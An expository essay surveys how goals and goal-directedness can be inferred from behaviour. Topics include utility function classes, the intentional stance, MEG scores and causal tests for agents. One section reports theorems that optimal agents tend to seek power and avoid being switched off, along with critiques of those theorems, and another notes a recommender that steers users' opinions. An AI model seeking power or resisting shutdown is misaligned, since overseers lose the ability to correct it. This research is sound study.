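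The agent doesn't have to perceive the reward as it acts. In Kosoy's illustration, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips works levers on a closed box of scrap metal. Its reward depends on the metal in the box, even when it can't see the metal. Opening a shutter on the box reveals the metal's shape but also ruins it. The machine can open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, but it must leave the shutter closed most of the time to keep any paperclips.

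Kosoy compared this class with a wider one, in which the reward may also depend on what the agent has observed so far. For any policy and any starting beliefs, some reward in the wider class makes the policy optimal, so being optimal for such a reward doesn't distinguish intelligent behaviour from unintelligent behaviour. Kosoy wrote only that being optimal for some function in the narrower class "seems like a stronger condition". The robot in two rooms shows that this condition excludes some behaviour if the route leaves no trace, but Kosoy's theorems don't establish how much it excludes in general.

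The definition also causes a problem when an agent can be destroyed. Suppose a bodyguard robot can block a bullet, but doing so would destroy it. If the robot observes the same thing forever after its destruction, all the situations in which it no longer exists count as one instrumental state with one reward, whether or not the person it was protecting survived. Kosoy suggested several repairs, each with a drawback. One is to let the reward depend on unobservable facts, which means giving up on rewards that the agent can learn about.

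### What most reward functions favour

Alex Turner took a different approach to function classes. A class can still be informative even if it permits every action in some situation, as long as most of its functions favour the same action. Filan (2021) described Turner's research as analysing AI agents through the range of goals they can achieve.

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where it must stay. The right door leads to a corridor with three rooms, and it can stay in any of them. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four rooms, and in 18 of these the best room is on the right. For each assignment where the left room is best, swapping its reward with that of any one of the three right-hand rooms gives an assignment where a right-hand room is best, so the ratio is three to one whatever the four rewards are.

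Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved general results of this type for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a Markov decision process, the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. They showed that if the environment has certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power, which includes keeping options open. Being switched off usually removes options, so staying on is optimal under most reward functions.

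The result depends on what the utility function can depend on. Suppose the single room on the left contains three buttons that do nothing. If utility depends only on the room, the ratio is still three to one. If utility can depend on the full record of actions, then "left, first button", "left, second button" and "left, third button" are three different outcomes, as many as there are on the right, so half of all rankings favour each door. Turner found that the tendency disappears in general for utility functions over complete histories of actions and observations. If utility depends on observations but not actions, the tendency returns, because the agent sees the same thing whichever button it presses.

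So the argument that capable agents will tend to seek power relies on a limited function class, just as the Allais argument does. Turner and Tadepalli later pointed out that the 2021 theorems also assume that the agent observes everything and acts optimally, whereas the real world isn't fully observable and a trained agent need not be even approximately optimal. They replaced optimality with a weaker property, retargetability, which roughly means that changing some setting of the decision procedure can redirect it towards different outcomes. They found that this is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies, and that many decision procedures have it, including some that learn.

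In these theorems, "most" refers to a count of functions. That count implies a probability only if training is about equally likely to produce any arrangement of the rewards, and developers don't choose rewards at random. In a discussion of Shah's essay, Turner acknowledged the possible objection that the rewards people provide don't come from the distribution in his proof. He thought this mattered little because one could still learn a lot about the underlying pressures from the results. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad examines the inference from such theorems to the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. That inference requires, at a minimum, evidence about the goals that real systems acquire.

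### Whether the class binds the system

The most serious objection to this approach, raised by Hoagy, is that the observer picks the function class as a modelling tool, but the system need not stay within it. Someone who chooses A and D can explain that walking away with nothing would hurt more after she had turned down a certain million. Her utility then depends on regret as well as money, and her choices are consistent. Hoagy writes that decision makers could use a function from outside the class and "laugh at our Dutch books" (sets of trades that guarantee an inconsistent person will lose money).

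Hoagy gave three answers. First, thinking in terms of classes clarifies what utility functions do. Second, it gives a more exact way to say that an agent "wants to steer the future in a consistent direction", a phrase that otherwise leaves unstated the assumption that only a few features of the future matter. Third, some limits may be natural for the systems people care about. Humans, for example, seem to simplify outcomes before they evaluate them. Hoagy also mentioned theories that brains work to predict a limited set of incoming signals. A system like that might come to behave in ways that one particular class describes well.

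The first two answers are about clarity and don't answer the objection. The third does, but only as an empirical claim about each kind of system, and Hoagy offered it tentatively. It does change what a failed description means. If an observer commits to "utility depends only on money" in advance and the person then chooses A and D, the observer learns that something besides money matters to her, or that she isn't maximising expected utility. The observer can learn this even if the class of utility functions doesn't constrain her, as long as the observer doesn't enlarge the class after seeing her choices.

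Hoagy applied this answer to the opposite extreme, a rock. Describing a rock as a maximiser requires such a broad class of utility functions, and the rock can do so little, that the description doesn't help predict anything. Hoagy added that utility represents decisions and a rock doesn't make any, but wasn't sure how anyone knows this and didn't think utility theory could settle it.

Shah had a different objection to limiting utility to states, which was that a snapshot of the world leaves out things people care about. Many people would refuse to lie even if lying helped them and they were sure nobody would find out. Two futures can end with the same money in the same account and no trace of how it got there, even though the owner earned it in one and stole it in the other. A utility function of the final state can't assign a higher value to the first, and neither can an instrumental reward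 function, since by assumption no later experiment could reveal the theft.

A commenter urged Shah to consider utility functions that depend only on the state, where the state includes no log of actions. Shah replied that he first wanted to know why an AI system would have preferences over states. He thought there were such reasons, for example that people will want to build systems that pursue goals.

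A description can depend on actions and still be informative. "She loses 5 units of utility for every lie, whoever hears it" depends on her actions as well as the outcome, but the penalty is the same each time, so an observer who has seen her turn down a few profitable lies can predict how she will respond to the next offer. The reward that fitted the cleaning robot also depends on actions, but it needs a separate entry for each starting room, so an observer can't use it to predict what the robot will do in a room where nobody has yet watched it choose.

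## An imperfect chess player

An observer could exclude rewards like the cleaning robot's, which need a new entry for every room, by limiting the length of a reward's description. Vanessa Kosoy suggested applying Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to both the utility function and the beliefs that the observer attributes to the system. If only the utility function had to be simple, the observer could explain every bad chess move by saying that the player wanted to win and believed that move would win, which would replace the long list of moves with a long list of beliefs.

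Kosoy's suggestion leads to much the same test as Fernandez's: treating a system as if it had goals, which philosophers call the intentional stance, is useful only if it shortens the description of what the system does.

### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, someone traces the electrical energy through the machine. From the design stance, they follow its program's instructions, assuming nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, they assume the computer has certain goals and information, and work out the most rational move.

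By 1971, the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict their moves from the program, so an opponent's best hope was to use the intentional stance. Dennett did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires, since the prediction is the same whatever the observer calls them.

With this method, the observer starts by assuming that the system is well designed for its goals, and revises that assumption downward when the system's play reveals flaws. Dennett noted that with people, observers first revise their view of what the person knew or wanted, and question the person's rationality only if that doesn't explain the behavior.

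In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) added that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data in full, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a frame of 900 black and white dots, which takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the dots form black bars with a few stray dots, "ten black, then ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" is shorter. Each stray dot makes the list of exceptions longer, and with enough of them the description is no shorter than listing every dot.

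### Rough bit counts

The same test works for a chess program. Suppose, for illustration, that the observer knows the rules and that each position offers 32 legal moves. Recording one move then takes 5 bits, because 32 is 2 to the power of 5. Recording the program's moves in a thousand games, at 40 moves per game, takes 200,000 bits.

Suppose the observer describes the program as trying to win by looking ahead. The goal might take 100 bits and the planner, the rule that turns a goal into moves, another 19,900. This description won't predict every move. Dennett remarked that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves. That leaves about three, so the observer needs roughly 1.7 more bits per move to record which one the program played.

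| Description | 1 game | 1,000 games | 20,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of moves | 200 | 200,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Table of rewards, plus "pick the highest" | 300 | 200,100 | 4,000,100 |
| "Win", plus a planner and corrections | 20,067 | 87,000 | 1,360,000 |
| The program's source code | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |

The goal and planner become shorter than the list after about 150 games. The table of rewards never does, because it contains the list. After about 11,600 games the source code is the shortest description, if the observer has it and the program involves no randomness. So whether the intentional stance is worthwhile depends on how much behaviour there is to describe and what else the observer knows.

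Statisticians use the same kind of count to choose between models. *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)* describes the method as minimising the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. It also expresses some reservations, partly because the answer depends on the coding scheme for models. In another programming language, the planner might take 10,000 bits, or 40,000.

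### Short descriptions of the world

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, 2021) proves a result that sounds like the same proposal, but it concerns the length of a description of the world, while Kosoy's limit applies to the description of the system.

An efficient code uses short strings for likely outcomes, so that an outcome with probability P takes −log₂ P bits. Suppose a win has utility 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. An observer can turn these utilities into probabilities by raising 2 to the power of each, which gives 4, 2 and 1, and dividing by the total, 7. In the resulting code, a win takes about 0.8 bits, a draw 1.8 and a loss 2.8. Each extra unit of utility saves one bit, so the moves that maximise expected utility also minimise the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome.

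The conversion works for any utility function over a finite set of outcomes, including the one Shah built for the twitching robot, so by itself it doesn't rule any of them out. A commenter on the post, localdeity, imagined a world with 2^100 possible states and a utility function that assigns 0 to a randomly chosen quarter of them and 1 to the rest. Bringing about a state with utility 1 shortens the description of the world only from 100 bits to 99.58. Writing down the utility function would take an enormous list, because the states it scores at 0 have no pattern. Kosoy's limit would exclude this function, but Wentworth's equivalence holds for it.

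### Separating goals from mistakes

Suppose a club player plays soundly except that she never sees a knight fork coming, a move in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. She often loses her queen this way. Most people would say she wants to win and has a blind spot, but her moves would be the same if she enjoyed losing her queen to knights.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether favoring short descriptions can separate what someone wants from their mistakes. They represent a person as a planner-reward pair (p, R). The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's reasoning, biases and oversights. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For the club player, the true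 pair might be a reward for winning and a planner that looks ahead but misses forks.

Even if an observer knows the player's whole policy, and so can't learn more by watching more games, every reward function is still compatible with that policy. This is because some planner returns that policy whatever reward function it is given.

Three of the compatible pairs are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate:

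- **A reward that encodes the policy.** As in Shah's construction, the move she would make in each position scores 1 and every other move scores 0. The planner picks the move with the highest immediate reward. According to this pair she has never made a mistake.
- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** Every move has a reward of 0, and the planner returns her policy regardless. According to this pair she wants nothing.
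- **A planner that minimises the negated reward.** The reward is −1 for each move she would make and 0 for the others, and the planner picks the move with the lowest immediate reward. According to this pair she always does what she least wants.

The difference matters to anyone building an assistant to help her. If the assistant infers that she wants to win, it will warn her about forks. If it infers the reward that encodes her policy, it will help her lose her queen. If it infers zero reward, it will have no reason to prefer any advice over any other, and if it infers the negated reward, it will try to stop her from making her usual moves.

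Armstrong and Mindermann measure such errors by regret, the gap between the best achievable total reward and the total actually achieved. They apply an earlier theorem, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. For example, suppose the assistant must recommend one of two moves without knowing which is worth 1 to her and which is worth −1. Recommending either move risks the maximum regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1, half the maximum, whichever move is better.

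### Why simplicity doesn't find the true pair

Results of this kind usually disappear once the observer prefers simpler hypotheses. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the shortest pair compatible with the policy. A program that outputs this pair needs only a few more bits to output the policy, because it just has to apply the planner to the reward.
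2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a few more bits to output any of the degenerate pairs. To build the reward that encodes the policy, for example, it checks whether a move is the one that the policy would choose.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair.

If the shortest pair for the club player takes 30,000 bits and the two conversions together take 50, each degenerate pair takes at most 30,050. A reward that encodes her policy can be a short program that runs a 30,000-bit description of how she plays and gives 1 point to the move it outputs. The earlier count grew by 5 bits with every move because it stored the rewards in a table.

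The argument assumes a programming language in which the conversions take little code. Someone could invent a language that represents the true pair by the single symbol "0", which would make the true pair the shortest. Dennett dealt with a similar trick in his example of the dots. Sending "F" as the name of a frame looks very short, but a system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame needs names as long as the full list of dots. Armstrong and Mindermann also set aside contrived languages, though they note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

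Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much. The reward that encodes the policy makes the planner slow, because it has to run the policy once for each of the 32 legal moves, but a slightly longer planner can recognise this kind of reward and run the policy just once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally long excludes the three degenerate pairs, but an observer can still meet that requirement by combining two of them, using the indifferent planner in some positions and the reward that encodes the policy in the rest.

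The argument so far shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much longer. One reason is that it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In experiments on anchoring, for example, thinking about an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais choices, participants differed on which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the policy doesn't determine the answers to such questions, the true pair has to contain them as extra information.

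One critic replied that the true planner-reward pair might still be the shortest. The degenerate pairs all contain the policy. If the shortest way to produce the policy is to apply the true planner to the true reward, then each degenerate pair contains the true pair plus some extra description, and is slightly longer. A small difference could be enough, since the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, and 50 bits would be decisive. The critic added that a similar argument would apply to physics. Someone could describe the history of the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor can't find the laws of nature.

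Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict events, whereas an observer who knows the whole policy can already predict everything the player will do. Dividing the policy into wants and mistakes is a further step. The critic has a point about the three degenerate pairs, because the theorem doesn't show that any of them is shorter than the true pair. That claim depends on the conjecture.

The objection is weaker against another pair that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which reverses both parts of the true one. In this pair the club player wants to lose, and her planner looks for the move that serves that goal worst, with the same blind spot for forks. "Lose" is about as short as "win", and "pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest". Neither pair is a wrapped version of the other, so we can't choose between them by counting the few extra bits that wrapping adds.

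The critic also doubted that simplicity is enough, but for a different reason. The shortest account of a person's behavior may not divide into a planner and a reward. It might have many parts, and people would have to argue about which ones an assistant should respect and which it should correct.

### Assumptions that would settle the question

The simplest remedy is to fix the planner in advance by assuming that the chess program always picks the best move for its goal. Simplicity then becomes useful again, because "win" is a short reward, while a reward that scores the program's own moves has to contain some description of those moves. This excludes lookup tables and, for a program that plays almost perfectly, identifies a sensible goal.

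For the club player, the same assumption gives the wrong answer. The observer can record each lost queen as an exception, which takes perhaps 10 bits, or add "she likes losing her queen to forks" to the reward, which takes perhaps 200 bits. After more than 20 forks, the false preference takes fewer bits than the exceptions, so simplicity favours the explanation that she wanted to lose her queen.

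Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning allow for errors by assuming that people are noisily rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This works for random slips, but the club player's error is systematic. If she had a 5 per cent chance of missing any one fork under this assumption, she would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of missing ten in a row. An observer who trusts the assumption will conclude that she didn't mind losing the queen.

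Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding a few "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Some earlier methods, for example, assume that a person may plan only a few steps ahead, and infer both the person's preferences and how far ahead they plan. Dennett's observers make a similar assumption when they ask what someone failed to notice before calling them irrational. Their assumption works well for the club player, who didn't see the fork, but her behaviour can't confirm it, since the degenerate pairs fit that behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann think people often agree about each other's aims because they share such assumptions, which they did not learn from observation alone. An assistant with a wrong assumption could make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

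Observing someone in several environments helps if the observer already knows how they plan. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) studied a case where the observer also knows the reward, and assumes that the agent maximises the expected utility of its total reward. Only the utility function, which represents the agent's attitude to risk, is unknown.

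Suppose the club player is offered a draw in a tournament where a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point. Set the utility of a loss at 0 and of a win at 1, and assume that if she plays on, she will either win or lose. If she accepts the draw when her chance of winning is 0.5, the utility of a draw is at least 0.5, but it could be 0.55 or 0.95. If she refuses a draw in another game when her chance is 0.7, its utility is at most 0.7. The observer still can't predict whether she would accept a draw at 0.6. The observer would learn nothing about her attitude to risk from a choice between a certain draw and a certain win, because every utility function that increases with points favours the win.

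Lazzati and Metelli proved that this problem is general. Two utility functions can fit an agent's behaviour equally well in one environment but predict different behaviour when the probabilities or the rewards change. Demonstrations from several environments reduce the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli describe learning the reward and the utility function together as the more interesting and challenging problem, and leave it open. That problem would still be easier than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because it assumes that the agent plans perfectly.

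Another option is to look inside the system. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat, and Bob has been betting as though he has them. Alice calls. Two different algorithms could produce this call. She may want money, estimate her chance of winning from the cards, which favour her, and call if it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, estimate her chance of winning from his confident betting, and call if it is below a half.

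This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the algorithm represent. A variable named "chance of winning" might track something else, and brains and neural networks don't have named variables. The failure to recover known tasks from the weights of small linear networks suggests how hard it can be to work out what the parts represent.

A system's origin is also evidence about its goal. Dennett imagined arriving on a planet of unfamiliar creatures and argued that natural selection would justify assuming that their behaviour generally helps them survive. Similarly, if developers trained a chess program by rewarding wins, "it tries to win and misses forks" is much more plausible than "it tries to lose and is bad at losing", even though the two descriptions are about equally short. Training history isn't conclusive, since the CoinRun agents received rewards only for coins and still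 ran past them to the wall.

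## An agent moving on a grid

The bit counts for the chess program were only illustrative, because nobody knows the length of the shortest planner that would produce its moves. On a small grid with a few possible goals, an observer can calculate how well a goal predicts what a system does. The result depends on what the observer compares the goal with, and researchers have used both simple reflexes and random movement for comparison.

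### Goals and reflexes

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. They call a system an agent if an observer describes it by what it optimises, and a device if the observer describes it by how it responds to each input. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but they think an observer would tend to describe it as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

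Each kind of description gives some probability to the behaviour that the observer saw. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The test system was a triangle that could move up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons, so there are only four possible utility functions. The agent picks a best move with some fixed probability, and the calculation averages over all values of that probability. A device's move depends only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. This gives 24 possible situations, each with its own probabilities of moving in the four directions. The calculation averages over those probabilities too.

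Suppose the triangle is already moving right and takes ten more steps that way along an empty corridor, with one balloon at the far end and the others behind the triangle. An agent does this with probability of about 1 in 44, which is a 1/4 chance of wanting that balloon times a 1/11 chance, averaged over all error rates, of making no mistakes. A device does it with probability 1 in 286. The behaviour is therefore 6.5 times as probable for an agent as for a device, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.87.

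Orseau and colleagues ran the calculation on several longer paths. The middle columns of this table give the negative natural logarithm of each probability, in nats, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
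| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The triangle that changed direction halfway counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues widened the class of agents for that path to include those that switch goals. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the agent figure is 92.1, and the device description scores better. The probability of switching shrinks as the run goes on, and each switch makes the agent description less probable, so an observer can't explain every path by inventing a new goal at each step.

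For the random path, the calculation favours a device, but neither description predicts the path well. Treating all four moves as equally likely gives 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is better than both. The formula compares only the two descriptions, so a probability of 0.92 for "device" means only that the device description predicted the path less badly than the other.

The result also depends on which devices the observer allows. Orseau and colleagues considered allowing every computable device, with shorter programs more probable. Some of those programs plan towards goals, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed the length of a program that does the planning, however long the observer watches. Penalising devices for running time as well would avoid this limit. But the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything might then look like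 an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of the utility function twice.

### A score for one utility function

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much better a utility function predicts a system's actions than the assumption that every action is equally likely. They call this score maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

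A utility function alone doesn't determine how often a system will make mistakes. For each achievable level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, to assume as little else as possible. In a Markov decision process, these policies differ only in one number, the rationality parameter β. For a single decision, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), the same rule as in noisily rational models of people. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. If β is negative, the worst actions are the most likely.

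The observer picks the β that best predicts the system's policy π. With n actions available at each step, the score is:

MEG(π) = max over β of the expected sum, over all steps, of [ln P_β(action taken) − ln(1/n)]

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, a β of ln 2 gives exactly this probability. The average log-probability of the mouse's choice is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

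Fitting β keeps the score independent of the utility function's unit. If β stayed at 1, the average log-probability for the mouse that always gets the cheese would be −0.13, but doubling all the utilities would change it to −0.018 without changing the preferences. When the observer fits β, doubling the utilities just halves β.

Suppose a system makes ten moves on a grid. At each step, one of the four possible moves is best and the other three are equally bad. A mistake is equally bad at every step.

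- If the system always makes the best move, the fitted policy predicts every move with certainty. The gain is ln 4 per step, or 13.9 nats in total.
- If it makes the best move 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random, the fitted policy gives 0.9 to the best move and 1/30 to each of the others. The average log-probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln(1/30), or −0.435, against −1.386 for random choice. The gain is 0.951 per step, or 9.5 nats in total.
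- If it moves at random, the score is 0.
- If it always avoids the best move and picks at random among the other three, the score is 10 × ln(4/3), or 2.9 nats.

A score of 13.9 nats means the behaviour is about a million times as probable under the utility function as under random choice. For 9.5 nats, the factor is about 13,500.

The system that avoids the best move scores above 0 because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's results, good or bad, are an accident. A utility function and its negative always get the same score. So the club player's score is the same whether the player wants to win and plans sensibly or wants to lose and plans backwards. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, making the score negative for any system that does worse than random, but this assumes that nobody plans backwards.

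### Widening the class

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest score that any function in the chosen class achieves. Adding functions to the class can therefore raise MEG but never lower it.

Suppose somebody rolls a die to choose ten moves, gets four up, three right, two left and one down, and builds a robot that repeats this sequence on every run. The robot's score depends heavily on the class:

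| The utility function may give | Best-fitting function | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Points for moving right | Rewards moving right | 0.06 |
| Points for any one direction | Penalises moving down | 0.7 |
| Separate points for each direction | Ranks up, right, left, down | 1.1 |
| Separate points for each direction at each step | Rewards the moves the robot makes | 13.9 |

With the widest class of utility functions, the robot scores as high as the system that always made the best move. The function in the last row is the one Shah built for the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility can depend freely on the system's own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They recommend defining utility over variables other than the actions, such as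 positions on the grid.

They tested both versions of the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and at each step wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the agent one extra square upwards. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown utility function, they used a small neural network that could assign any value to each square, and trained it to predict the agent's moves as well as possible.

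In one experiment, they extended the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. The score for the unknown function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does.

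The true reward depends only on the agent's square, so a network that can represent it should score at least 37.8, but the first row shows an average of 34.3 over several runs. The search can get stuck on a function that isn't the best, so the result is only a lower bound.

In the other experiment, the agent sometimes acted at random. When it did so 10 per cent of the time, the true reward scored 2.4 and the best function found scored 26.1. At 90 per cent, both scored below 0.1. The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 is much steeper than the fall from 13.9 to 9.5 in the worked example, probably because a single β has to account for every mistake. Under the model, serious mistakes, such as a step towards the cliff, should be much rarer than minor ones, but this agent made both equally often.

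### Variables, environments and baselines

MEG can be misleadingly low if a system is trying to control something that isn't among the variables the observer chose. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goals.

The score also doesn't distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one. If the walker's umbrella affects her health next week only through whether she gets wet today, she will look at least as goal-directed towards staying dry as towards staying healthy. This helps an observer who can't wait a week, but the observer can't tell from the score whether she cares about staying dry for its own sake.

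The choice of environments affects the result because MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the system reaches. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different parts of the grid. Behaviour on CoinRun's original levels also couldn't show whether an agent wanted the coin or wanted to reach the far end. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a language-model agent's moves were further from optimal on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles.

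*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives a limit on what behaviour in one environment can reveal about a system's goal. It groups goals together if they lead to the same policy after every history that can arise there. An observer can learn the group from the system's behaviour but cannot learn which goal within the group it has. Suppose a system has one of four equally likely goals, and two of them lead to the same policy. Identifying the goal takes 2 bits of information, but the system's behaviour can provide at most 1.5 bits on average. Watching for longer in the same environment won't provide the rest, so the observer needs an environment where the two goals lead to different actions.

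The choice of baseline can matter just as much. If the triangle in the corridor has exactly ten steps to reach the balloon, its ten moves to the right get the maximum MEG score of 13.9 nats, measured against random choice. Compared with reflexes, the same moves favoured a goal by a factor of only 6.5, or 1.9 nats, because the reflex "keep going right" predicts them nearly as well.

A uniform baseline also depends on how the observer counts actions. If an engineer gives the triangle four extra buttons that do nothing, and it moves exactly as before without ever pressing them, its score still rises to 10 × ln 8, or 20.8 nats. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different scale, where 0 is random performance and 1 is the best a system could do with its own capabilities, so a system with weak capabilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

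### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected in *Discovering Agents* that a method like Orseau and colleagues' might classify a rock as an agent if it happened to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, and the method considers only what a system actually does. They also pointed out that a goal can't shorten the description of a very simple system, such as one that makes a single choice between left and right.

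Under their own causal definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The twitching robot isn't one either, because its random number generator would produce the same twitches if somebody swapped the wires to its motors.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse standing on the middle of three squares. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it tries to go right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30 per cent if it tries to go left.

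The experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants the cheese switches to going left, while one that goes right by habit keeps going right. The same happens if the cheese stays where it was but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the opposite way from the one it chose.

Further experiments separate ends from means, which MEG doesn't do. If the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it stands, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The mouse still adapts to where the cheese is when its position affects whether it gets the cheese. No later effect of getting the cheese explains this, so by this test the cheese is what the mouse values.

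Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning, where a policy whose parameters no longer change generally isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. Such a policy might still be an agent if it can observe that its actions now have different effects and its training prepared it to respond.

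The test can also reveal influence that designers meant to rule out. Other researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from past clicks. If people's opinions had responded differently to the content, the model would have predicted different clicks, and the recommender would have learned to make different recommendations. By their definition, such a recommender is influencing the user's opinions in a goal-directed way.

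*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases what it calls functional agency on the causal definition. MacDermott and colleagues credit the definition as their inspiration but object that its test gives a yes or no rather than the degree they want. They also object that an observer must label some variables as mechanisms, meaning the rules that determine how other variables behave, and that whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on those labels. They concede that MEG may not hold up outside the situations where an observer measured it, and suggest that combining it with experiments like Kenton and colleagues' could fix this.

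Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves out the cheese, the test identifies the mouse's position as what the mouse values.

### Whether the score belongs to the system

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that, for nearly all systems with inputs and outputs, whether they are meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. In the balloon experiments, the reference point includes the four goals and the 24 situations. An observer who added "keep running in circles" to the goals might well have classified the circling triangle as an agent.

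But an observer who has to choose a reference point can have good reasons for the choice. For example, someone who worries that a recommender is changing people's opinions has reason to include those opinions among the variables. Once the observer has fixed the goals and the reflexes, the triangle's behaviour can still be evidence against either description, as it was against the agent description when the triangle ran in circles.

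*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a model fits a system. One of its examples is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. MEG gives every policy a score of 0 there, because nothing the mouse does affects its utility. The paper objects that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is a good reason to report the maximum possible score alongside the actual one, since a maximum of 0 shows that the maze can't test whether a mouse wants cheese.

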